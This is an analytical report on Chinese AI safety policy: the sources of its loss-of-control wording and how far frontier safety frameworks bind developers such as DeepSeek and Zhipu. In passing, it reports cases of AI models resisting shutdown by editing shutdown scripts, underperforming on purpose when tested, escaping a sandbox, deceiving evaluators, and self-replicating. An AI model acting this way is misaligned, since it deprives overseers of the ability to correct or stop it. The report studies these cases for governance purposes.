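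Choosing embodied AI, such as robotics, may not do much to help China's leaders avoid the chip problem either. According to Graylin and colleagues, China's real weakness in robotics is the software that controls movement, and training that software also takes advanced chips.

### Acts that would show a change

ChinaTalk suggested watching for the government or major investors to start concentrating resources and change their tone at the same time. The Five-Year Plan already calls for a national computing network and for exploring the construction of very large AI clusters. In DigiChina's forum, however, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explained the network as a way to reduce waste by sending work to half-idle data centres, after local governments built too many. By her figures, about 28 per cent of Chinese organisations' computing runs in the cloud, compared with roughly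 60 per cent in America.

Such pooling helps thousands of users share spare capacity. A state that expected AGI from scaling would instead take chips away from ordinary users and give them to one or two laboratories for a single enormous training run. It might also merge competing laboratories or stop them from publishing their models. There are a few hints of closer state involvement. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned and mention July 2026 press reports that Beijing was considering limits on the export of its best models. Both could equally reflect a wish to protect a valuable industry.

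Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is the clearest evidence so far of how Chinese leaders view scaling. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chipmakers, as Chan recounts. A government that believed a few more months of scaling would decide which country leads this century would probably have bought every chip it could. The limits hurt Chinese developers less than they might have, because developers could rent better chips abroad, but Washington is now making that harder. If Beijing responds by lifting its import limits and sending the chips to one laboratory, its leaders will have moved much closer to the American view of scaling.

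## Where the loss-of-control language in Chinese policy comes from

Since 2024, official Chinese writers have described AI escaping human control in growing detail, though China's leaders have not adopted an American timetable for AGI. In September 2024 a technical committee wrote that it could not rule out a loss of control. By November 2026 Qing Yuan was writing in *Qiushi* that the most advanced models already showed signs of it. The 2024 wording closely resembles earlier English texts, while the later wording mostly resembles earlier Chinese ones.

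### The texts in order

| Date | Text and rank | Key wording | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision (Central Committee decision) | 建立人工智能安全监管制度, "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" | A general duty to supervise AI safety |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 (technical guidance) | 自我复制, "self-replication" | AI that gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power |
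| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 (technical guidance) | 防范失控, "preventing loss of control" | A sudden leap in intelligence that comes before the rest |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai (leader's speech) | 始终处于人类控制之下, "always remain under human control" | The top leader's authority |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 (technical guidance) | 自我递归提升, "recursive self-improvement" | Self-improvement as a present trend; models that refuse to shut down |
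| November 2026 | Qing Yuan's article in *Qiushi* (signed article in a Party journal) | 威胁人类生存, "threaten human survival" | Goals at odds with human expectations, during an intelligence explosion |

The highest-ranking texts are the least explicit. The Central Committee's clause is 12 characters long and does not mention any particular danger. Xi called for better measures against *shikong* (loss of control) but did not mention self-replication, machines with their own goals or human extinction. Those ideas appear only in non-binding guidance and one signed article, so officials can quote them or safely ignore them, depending on whether they take them seriously.

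### From a remote possibility to a present trend

Framework 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a report by a European standards project in China, its drafters presented it as a way to carry out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative had asked for more "controllability" (可控性) in AI but said little about what might go wrong. The Framework warned that a future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) calls this China's first explicit loss-of-control scenario.

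In September 2025, Framework 2.0 turned the 2024 list into a sequence of events. AI would first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and only then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Adding the leap as a cause made the Framework resemble the Western account of an intelligence explosion much more closely. Framework 2.0 also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles.

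*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes Framework 2.0 as a joint effort by technical bodies under the CAC, research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. A new appendix lists human control as its first principle and suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer think the drafters wrote mainly for Chinese readers. The CAC released the Framework during its domestic cybersecurity week, when it could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly. The intended audience matters because a warning written for foreigners would be poor evidence of what Chinese regulators worry about.

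Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that Framework 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website explained the new principle as a guard against loss of control that threatens human survival and development. Officially approved commentary therefore covered extinction well before *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's article.

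The standards committee TC260 issued the latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). The framework's preface says that AI has already shown (已显现出) a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn by themselves and recursively improve. It calls for vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. The English summary printed with Thorbecke's column is milder, saying that AI "may show" such a trend.

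Framework 3.0 also includes a box of examples, credited only to "industry reports". It describes models that refused to stop when a user told them to, and changed or disabled the script that would have shut them down. Others detected that they were being tested and performed badly on purpose. Another broke out of its isolated environment and into a real outside system while trying to improve its test score. This last example is almost certainly the OpenAI incident of July 2026. The shutdown example closely matches experiments that the American group Palisade Research published in 2025, in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown script. Framework 3.0 took these facts from foreign laboratories without naming them.

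The English half of the document also helps clarify the ambiguous term *shikong*. The drafters' own English heading for the principle is "preventing loss of control", and the Chinese text beneath it gives the uncontrolled behaviour of AI agents as an example. In the Framework, at least, *shikong* covers what Western safety researchers mean by "loss of control".

None of this is binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says regulators may use Framework 3.0 as a benchmark when they supervise companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests the CAC uses these yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy. If so, the CAC has its own reason to add risks each year.

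### How the wording moved between Xi and the drafters

Xi's speech of July 2026 came between two versions of the Framework, and its wording is close to both. He asked countries to pay great attention to AI's "inherent and derived" risks (内生和衍生风险). According to Wen's account of the three versions, Framework 1.0 already included the category of inherent risks, and Framework 2.0 added derived ones. Xi's call for measures to prevent *shikong* repeats that term and two other characters from Framework 2.0's new principle. His speechwriters had probably read the Framework or a briefing based on it, though outsiders can't rule out that the speech and the Framework both drew on some internal document.

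Framework 3.0 in turn borrowed Xi's wording. It opens with his description of AI innovation and promises to look for answers to the four questions he had raised in Shanghai. Its section on loss of control copies 50 consecutive characters from his speech, which call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and end with the demand that AI always remain under human control. Qing Yuan copied the same 50 characters two months later. Xi repeated the phrase about human control in Washington on 24 September, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

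That phrase is older than any of the six texts. It appeared in the 2021 ethical norms from Xue Lan's advisory body, which came out more than a year before ChatGPT and two years before the Bletchley summit, so the Western warnings of 2023 cannot have been their source. But human control was already a common idea among people who wrote AI principles when the norms were written. European Union guidelines had asked for human oversight of AI in 2019, and China had endorsed the G20's "human-centred" AI principles that year. The advisory body did not need a theory of AI escaping human control to adopt the idea.

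### Tests for borrowing

A few simple tests can help to tell borrowing from resemblance:

1. Distinctive phrase: the two texts share wording, or an unusual combination of ideas, that separate writers would be unlikely to choose.
2. Citation: the Chinese author names the foreign work.
3. Order in time: the foreign text appeared early enough for the Chinese author to use it.
4. Documented contact: a known person, meeting or translation connects the two.
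5. No earlier domestic source: no Chinese writer had already made the same point.

Of these tests, a distinctive phrase provides the best evidence, for the same reason that the wrong page count revealed copying in the coverage of "AI 2027". A citation would be conclusive, but its absence means little, because Chinese official texts seldom credit anyone except Party leaders and Party documents.

Publication dates can only rule out a source. For instance, Amodei's essay on slowing AI development came out on a Saturday, and TC260 published Framework 3.0 the following Monday. Both describe AI that speeds up its own development, but TC260 could not have drafted, cleared and translated a document of about 130 pages over a weekend.

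An earlier Chinese source shows that a later writer could have found an idea without reading anything foreign. It does not prove that the idea began in China, since the earlier author may have borrowed it from abroad. Where an idea began and where a particular author got it are therefore separate questions.

The evidence that Framework 3.0 drew on Xi's speech is clear. The two share a distinctive 50-character phrase, and the drafters refer to his four questions. He gave the speech two months before the framework came out, and officials are expected to study it. The evidence is much weaker in all of the foreign cases.

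### One sentence from *Qiushi*

In the key sentence of his article, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. He adds that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals inconsistent with human expectations, and that major risks to human survival might even appear. The sentence contains five ideas, each with a different history.

"Frontier models" (前沿模型) is the newest term. The English version spread in the summer of 2023, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. That November, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which is mostly about "frontier AI". But 前沿 has long been an ordinary Chinese word for the leading edge of any technology, so a Chinese writer could have coined the term without borrowing from English.

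The reference to signs of escape (脱离人类约束的迹象) is a factual claim, which nobody could have made until models were good enough to misbehave in this way. When Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, he was making a prediction. Qing Yuan gives no example. He may have meant the OpenAI incident, which *People's Daily* discussed in August and a United Nations scientific panel reviewed in September. A Chinese report on the panel's briefing, carried by the portal Sina, adds that the agent deceived evaluators and tried to hide its cheating. He could also have been thinking of a Chinese model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got around a British test environment in August, according to The Straits Times. Either way, he could have found similar claims in Framework 3.0. Qiushi's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) is a copy of Xinhua's notice of the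 Framework, which the journal posted on its website the day after the release. The notice is short and does not mention disobedient models, but it shows that the journal's staff knew of the document.

"Intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) has the clearest origin. I. J. Good used the English phrase in his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Good opened the essay by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and later writers treated meeting that condition as the main problem. Chinese readers could find the idea in the 2011 translation of Ray Kurzweil's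 *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2015 translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and a 2021 paper by Gao Wen and his co-authors.

The idea of goals at odds with human expectations (与人类预期不一致的目标) goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In *Science* in 1960, he warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Gao and his co-authors also give a Chinese version of this. Western researchers now call the problem "alignment" (对齐 in Chinese), but Qing Yuan doesn't use that term. His word for "expectations" (预期) also appears in a Framework 3.0 heading on models whose behaviour departs from expectations (行为偏离预期). The match points to a domestic source, but only weakly, because the word is common.

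The threat to human survival (威胁人类生存) has been a theme of fiction since Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes of human extinction. In China, Gao's 2021 paper predicted catastrophe unless countermeasures were taken, and Zeng Yi signed the extinction statement in 2023. The commentary on the CAC's website followed, as did a line in Framework 3.0 that calls for timely action against risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). A July 2026 Fudan University report referred to the age of superintelligence in its title. By November, Qing Yuan had several Chinese precedents for worrying about extinction.

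The table uses the tests to grade how strong the case is for two claims: that the idea came to China from abroad ("foreign origin"), and that Qing Yuan himself took it from a foreign text ("direct borrowing").

| Idea | Tests met | Tests not met | Foreign origin | Direct borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Order in time; contact at Bletchley | Citation; the phrase is only partly distinctive | Probable | Weak |
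| Signs of escape | Order in time; contact through news reports | Phrase; citation; earlier Chinese sources exist | Strong for the incidents, weak for the wording | Weak |
| Intelligence explosion | Phrase; order in time; contact through translations | Citation; earlier Chinese sources exist | Strong | Possible |
| Goals at odds with expectations | Order in time; contact through scientists | Phrase; citation; earlier Chinese sources exist | Probable | Weak |
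| Threat to survival | Order in time; contact through scientists | Phrase; citation; earlier Chinese sources exist | Probable | Weak |

Contact is hard to judge because the byline gives no institution for Qing Yuan, and the article names only Xi and the World Bank as sources. The intelligence explosion gets a better grade for direct borrowing because Framework 3.0 uses a different term in its preface, "recursive self-improvement". Qing Yuan must therefore have found 智能爆发 somewhere else, possibly in a foreign work but more likely in Chinese discussion of one. If the phrase means only a loose "burst", as some readers think, the grade falls to weak, because any writer might describe a fast-growing technology that way.

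### The stronger case: the list of 2024

The best evidence of foreign influence is the list of dangers in Framework 1.0, published two years earlier. The list includes an unusual combination of resources, self-replication and power. A regulator who started from everyday problems with AI would probably think of fraud, bias or leaks, and would have little reason to imagine software that copies itself to compete with people.

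Western researchers had been using the combination for some time. In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an advanced AI with almost any goal would try to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it reach that goal. In March 2023 OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 described tests of whether the model could replicate itself and acquire resources, and discussed "power-seeking" as a risk. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* on 20 May. They described systems that might gather money, influence decision-makers and copy themselves across servers worldwide to avoid interference.

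Their *Science* paper has the best documented connection to Chinese policy advisers. It was the final version of a 2023 paper whose co-authors included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, and it appeared less than four months before Framework 1.0. Tsinghua published a full Chinese translation. Other routes included a Beijing dialogue in March 2024, whose participants proposed red lines against self-replication and power-seeking.

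Framework 1.0 also expects AI to become self-aware, an item on the list that does not fit this source. Most Western safety researchers think consciousness is irrelevant, because a system can pursue a harmful goal without having any experiences. Gao and his co-authors, however, had treated consciousness as part of what distinguishes AGI from ordinary AI. Framework 1.0 seems to combine a Western list of behaviours with an idea already current among Chinese scientists.

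The list was probably borrowed directly from the paper, although it doesn't cite it. The two share a distinctive combination of items, the paper came first, and its authors had contact with the drafters. An earlier Chinese text with the same combination would considerably weaken this judgement, as would evidence that the drafters worked from a general Chinese survey of AI risks without consulting any of the paper's authors.

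Later changes are easier to explain by the influence of Chinese scientists. In July 2025, three months after he briefed the Politburo, Zheng Nanning warned at the World AI Conference that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Framework 2.0, which refers to a sudden leap in intelligence, came out less than two months later. Zheng's Politburo briefing has not been published, so it is unclear whether he gave the leaders the same warning. The conference also exposed officials more directly to foreign influence, as several of them met Geoffrey Hinton privately to discuss AI safety.

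AI's own progress probably mattered more than any of these contacts. A guest in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes the change in Beijing's attitude largely to advances in the technology, and then to Chinese groups that brought the issue to the leadership. The guest thinks officials had put loss of control on the agenda without deciding what they thought of it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a similar hesitation at a major state-affiliated think tank, whose experts accepted that AGI might escape control but made it a medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely to happen soon.

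### What the same texts reject

Immediately after demanding human control, Xi complained about stretching the concept of national security (泛化国家安全概念) and putting one country's security above that of others, though he did not name a country.

Framework 3.0 lists among its risks that "a few countries" use technological monopoly and export controls to block the global supply of chips, software and tools. It also criticises closed models because their makers design the safety mechanisms alone and outsiders have little means of checking them. This is a fair technical point, and it also favours Chinese developers, most of whom publish their models. The framework is fairly even-handed, adding that users can strip the safety mechanisms out of open models and that no developer can then repair every copy. It calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

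Qing Yuan goes furthest, accusing some countries of treating AI as a security matter to use it as a tool, through repeated rounds of export controls. He also accuses them of forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations and imposing a single set of values. He says this has damaged trust so badly that countries can hardly cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing or joint risk assessment.

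Qing Yuan's warning about extinction supports this argument. Immediately after it, he writes that such risks ignore borders and that no country can handle them alone, which leads to his case for the United Nations and the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. A sceptic could fairly conclude that the warning is there to promote Chinese diplomacy. But he had already described forged recordings of politicians and automated attacks on water and power systems in several countries, which were enough to make the case for cooperation. He did not need to add that AI might threaten human survival, and doing so gave some support to the American researchers whom *Global Times* had attacked two months before.

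Qing Yuan's remedies are much milder than the warning. He wants research on trustworthy AI, faster detection of faults, and red lines, though he does not say what the lines should be. He also wants room for industry to experiment, and he opposes a single regulatory model for all countries. He says cooperation should begin with "low-sensitivity" subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may build trust, as he hopes, but it would not directly address the risk of a model escaping human control.

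On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website published two long extracts from the article. The first repeated the warning about human survival, so the editors evidently did not regret printing it. The second repeated the remedies, including Xi's line about national security. The editors left out the middle of the article, which attacks export controls and exclusive clubs. Xi and Trump had met eight days earlier and agreed, by Trump's account, to work on joint guardrails for AI, so the editors may have wanted a friendlier tone. They may also have thought readers would least miss the middle section, which is mostly about slow negotiations and overlapping forums.

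## Whether borrowed safety frameworks bind Chinese developers

Qing Yuan called for red lines without saying what they should be. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had proposed its own more than a year earlier, and on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek explained how it would decide whether a model was too close to red lines to release. Both the laboratory and DeepSeek follow a method that American companies and researchers developed in 2023. The method has clearly changed what Chinese developers write, but there are few known cases of it restraining a developer.

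### How a frontier safety framework works

A developer first names the model abilities it considers dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for each one, such as giving substantial help to a person with basic scientific training. It then tests new models, ideally with their refusals weakened so that the tests measure their full abilities. The developer promises in advance to act if a model crosses a threshold, perhaps by adding filters, guarding the model's files against theft or cancelling the release.

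Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. An outline from METR (2025) also covers outside evaluators, serious incidents, and the risks of models a developer uses only in-house.

The developer sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has passed, so the method depends heavily on the developer's honesty. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that developers of the most advanced AI had applied few of the principles that other safety-critical industries had refined over decades. That criticism applies to American companies as much as Chinese ones.

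### The pledges of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the Paris summit of February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Lee notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. No government can penalise a company for breaking these promises.

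The most detailed framework with Zhipu's name on it appeared in November 2026, 21 months after the Paris deadline. Zhipu wrote it with Concordia AI as advice for developers in general, so it does not describe what Zhipu will do with its own next model.

Many more Chinese companies signed the domestic pledge of December 2024, which the AI Industry Alliance of China coordinates. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about their work. But the pledge lacks the parts of the Seoul commitments that could cost a company money, which are the thresholds and the promise to hold back a dangerous model. The alliance is an industry body and cannot fine its members.

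### Yellow lines and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the first full Chinese safety framework in July 2025. Its red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines are early warnings, each based on a concrete way a model could contribute to such an outcome. The lines depend on where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which abilities would make the harm possible.

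A model below the yellow lines is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

The laboratory connects these zones to Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should keep pace with capability. The law is a goal, not an observed regularity, and the angle cannot be measured because safety and capability have no common unit. But a developer is plainly below the 45° line if its models become more capable while their safety scores fall.

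The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the scheme to 18 models from seven companies. Eight were Chinese, all from Alibaba or DeepSeek, and most of the others were American. The laboratory tested none of its own models. Some of the tests ran on Inspect, a tool from Britain's AI safety institute.

| Risk | What the testers looked for | Result, July 2025 |
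|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find hidden text; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical | Correcting laboratory procedures; answering hazardous questions | Most models may be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
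| Deception | Lying under pressure; doing badly on tests on purpose | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Seeming to follow a set goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to another machine without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents cooperating in fraud | No zone assigned |

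No model crossed a red line. The biological result is the least certain, because the laboratory needed more detailed study to tell whether most models were in the yellow zone. The report also found that safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models, so the industry was slipping below the laboratory's own 45-degree line, which represents safety and capability advancing at the same rate.

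The laboratory updated the report in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. It adds harder cyberattack scenarios and studies "mis-evolution", in which an agent changes for the worse as it adds to its own memory and tools. It also tests some remedies.

More recent results are worse. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Neither Concordia, which publishes these scores, nor the Shanghai laboratory, which sorts models into zones, has the authority to make developers such as Alibaba or DeepSeek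 withdraw a model.

### A framework for models that anyone can download

The American method assumes that a developer keeps control of its model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter questions, ban users and switch the model off. Most leading Chinese developers give up that control by publishing their models' weights, the numbers a model uses to compute its answers.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia AI and Zhipu, examines which safeguards fail when a model's weights are public. The yellow zone of the Shanghai framework's second edition, from July 2026, relies on checking users' identities, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where a model runs, none of which works after the weights are released. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not help much either, because a few steps of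 further training can often remove the refusals. Attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples.

The paper therefore calls for lower thresholds for open models. It recommends that developers test what a well-funded team could get a model to do after modifying it, since that team could then share the modified version with less skilled people. The most durable protection it found is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, although a user can still supply that material later. The paper does not settle who is responsible when someone modifies an open model and causes harm. It also leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse.

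Zhipu had already put part of this into practice. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would delay publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu let selected security partners test the model first, then widened access before publishing the weights.

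This is the best example of a Chinese developer changing a release because of a dangerous ability. But a two-week delay is a small burden on the developer, and it only gives defenders time to fix some flaws before attackers get the same model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks and have set no date for lifting that requirement.

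### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, according to a report Lee cites. In a paper that tech360.tv described, DeepSeek advised developers who used open models to adopt "comparable risk control measures", which left much of the responsibility with those developers.

The 12-page policy summary of December 2026 adopts more of it. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will now approve a model separately for its own online service and for download. Before publishing any weights, it will test the model without the filters that protect the online service. In a Concordia AI test a week earlier, a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 per cent of trials without the filters and in 12 per cent with them.

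DeepSeek assigns a model a level for each of four risks, by comparing it with other companies' models:

- **L1:** weaker than the best open model. DeepSeek can publish the weights after standard checks.
- **L2:** at least as strong as the best open model, but weaker than the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close the model is to the red lines, reduce the risks, consider a phased release and get its ethics committee's approval.
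- **L3:** at least as strong as the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if it has documented a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines.

The comparison makes the policy easy to apply, but it also means a model's level can change when a competitor releases another model. Suppose, using invented scores, that the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is at L2. If a competitor then publishes an open model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without becoming any safer. The least cautious developer can therefore lower the level of everyone else's models. DeepSeek could reply that withholding a model achieves little when people can download a stronger one. That is true of a single release, but Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

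American companies have kept similar discretion. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

The red lines do not move in this way. They come from the second edition of the Shanghai framework, which is the clearest sign that the framework has influenced a leading developer. But DeepSeek sets no numerical limits and relies on expert judgement. It has promised to state in each future model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it published, but not to publish the full analysis of its most capable models. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek issues AI risk management policy"; Liu, 2026) reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when necessary. Liu doubts that companies will keep such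 promises when safety conflicts with profit.

DeepSeek's policy likely reflects some European influence. It groups all the company's concerns under "systemic risk" (系统性风险), as 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) ("DeepSeek issues AI systemic risk management policy") reports. The European Union uses the same umbrella term, whereas the Shanghai laboratory uses it for only one of its categories. DeepSeek's four risks (cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control) also match the four in the EU's code of practice, except that the code adds radiological and nuclear weapons. This match would be weak evidence without the shared term, because the Shanghai framework covers much the same risks.

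DeepSeek also has a practical reason to learn the European terms. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. It requires developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act may therefore bind Chinese developers more firmly than the foreign ideas they adopted voluntarily.

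### What Chinese regulators can enforce

| Text | Who enforces it | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Nobody | Criticism |
| AI Industry Alliance pledge | Nobody with power to punish | Criticism |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory framework | Each developer that adopts it | Nothing, unless the developer acts |
| DeepSeek's policy | Its own ethics committee | The committee can refuse to publish a model's weights |
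| AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody directly | Nothing by itself, though regulators may use it as a benchmark |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | The CAC and the bodies that issued them with it | No specific penalty reported; other laws may apply |
| Content rules and model filing | The CAC and its local offices | A developer cannot lawfully launch; the CAC can order corrections or suspend a service, and other laws allow fines |

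The filing system is powerful because developers must complete a security assessment and register a chatbot before offering it to the public, so officials do not have to prove later that the chatbot caused harm. As Colville noted, developers face no comparable pressure over catastrophic risk.

The agent guidelines come closest to bringing loss of control into regulation. The Straits Times reports that they require developers to "improve" how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents. They list "operational loss of control" among the risks and say users should have the final decision over what an agent does. The measures read like ordinary engineering advice for a product that might delete the wrong files, but they would also help with a more dangerous agent. The requirement to "improve" is hard to enforce because almost any company can show some improvement. Unlike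 Anthropic, China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, though its standards let developers commission outside assessments.

Voluntary Chinese texts can quickly gain legal force. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first AI Safety Governance Framework, and that standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after the framework's second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The labelling standards came first partly because regulators already cared about online content and could easily check for a label. A standard on loss of control would need reliable tests, and Sheehan and Singer judged that China trailed the United States in testing for frontier risks.

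Courts could also hold developers to these frameworks. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court on harm caused by AI. For software such as chatbots, a victim must show that the provider was at fault, and the official commentary says that more autonomous systems call for more care. A judge deciding what a careful developer would have done might look at TC260's framework or at the company's own policy. DeepSeek's document could then be used against it, which gives other companies a reason to write vaguer ones.

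### What companies publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

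The count probably exaggerates the problem. Nine companies could not have released 857 frontier models, so most must be small models, specialised models or minor variants. American companies often publish little about such models too. China Economic Review also notes that companies may test privately, as DeepSeek reportedly did. A fairer measure would count only the strongest model each Chinese and American company released each year. Still, nine results at launch is very few for companies that had signed a pledge to be more open.

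Outside testers have found weak safeguards too. Concordia AI reports that a state-affiliated Chinese think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient protection against misuse for cyberattacks. NIST, the American government's standards institute, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 would help develop such attacks and refused fewer sensitive biological questions than American models. But it also found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open models. NIST belongs to a government that is competing with China, which gives it a reason to find fault that the Chinese think tank did not have.

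Companies have begun to hire for this work. In October 2026 ByteDance's research unit, Seed, announced a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* describes it as the first of its kind at a leading Chinese laboratory. The name is almost certainly borrowed from OpenAI, which has had a "Preparedness" team since 2023. ByteDance is recruiting 10 researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). That is few for a company of its size but may be many by Chinese standards. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that each of the main Chinese developers has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They run a safety community in China and are seeking funding, so they have a reason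 to stress the shortage, but they also know many of the people involved.

### The same tests applied to Western companies

Western signatories of the Seoul commitments have broken promises too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published its documentation in August. These were among the most capable models at the time, so the delays mattered more than missing paperwork for a minor Chinese model would.

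OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally publish long safety reports with their main models, so critics expect a report and can complain when it is late. Chinese companies have not yet created that expectation.

Some American companies have also made larger sacrifices. Liu reports that OpenAI paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. No Chinese company is known to have done anything similar. This may be partly because Chinese models reach dangerous thresholds later, but GLM-5.3 was close enough to the American models in hacking ability that this excuse is becoming less convincing.

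American law has also started to enforce companies' own promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Within weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. China has no comparable law that would let a regulator punish DeepSeek solely for ignoring its new policy.

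The first DeepSeek model to reach L2 or L3 will be a good test of the policy. If DeepSeek delays or withholds the weights while a competitor publishes a similar model, it will have lost users by following the borrowed framework. If it approves every L2 or L3 model on schedule without publishing its analysis, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the reviews were careful or a formality.

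## What US-China dialogues on AI have passed on

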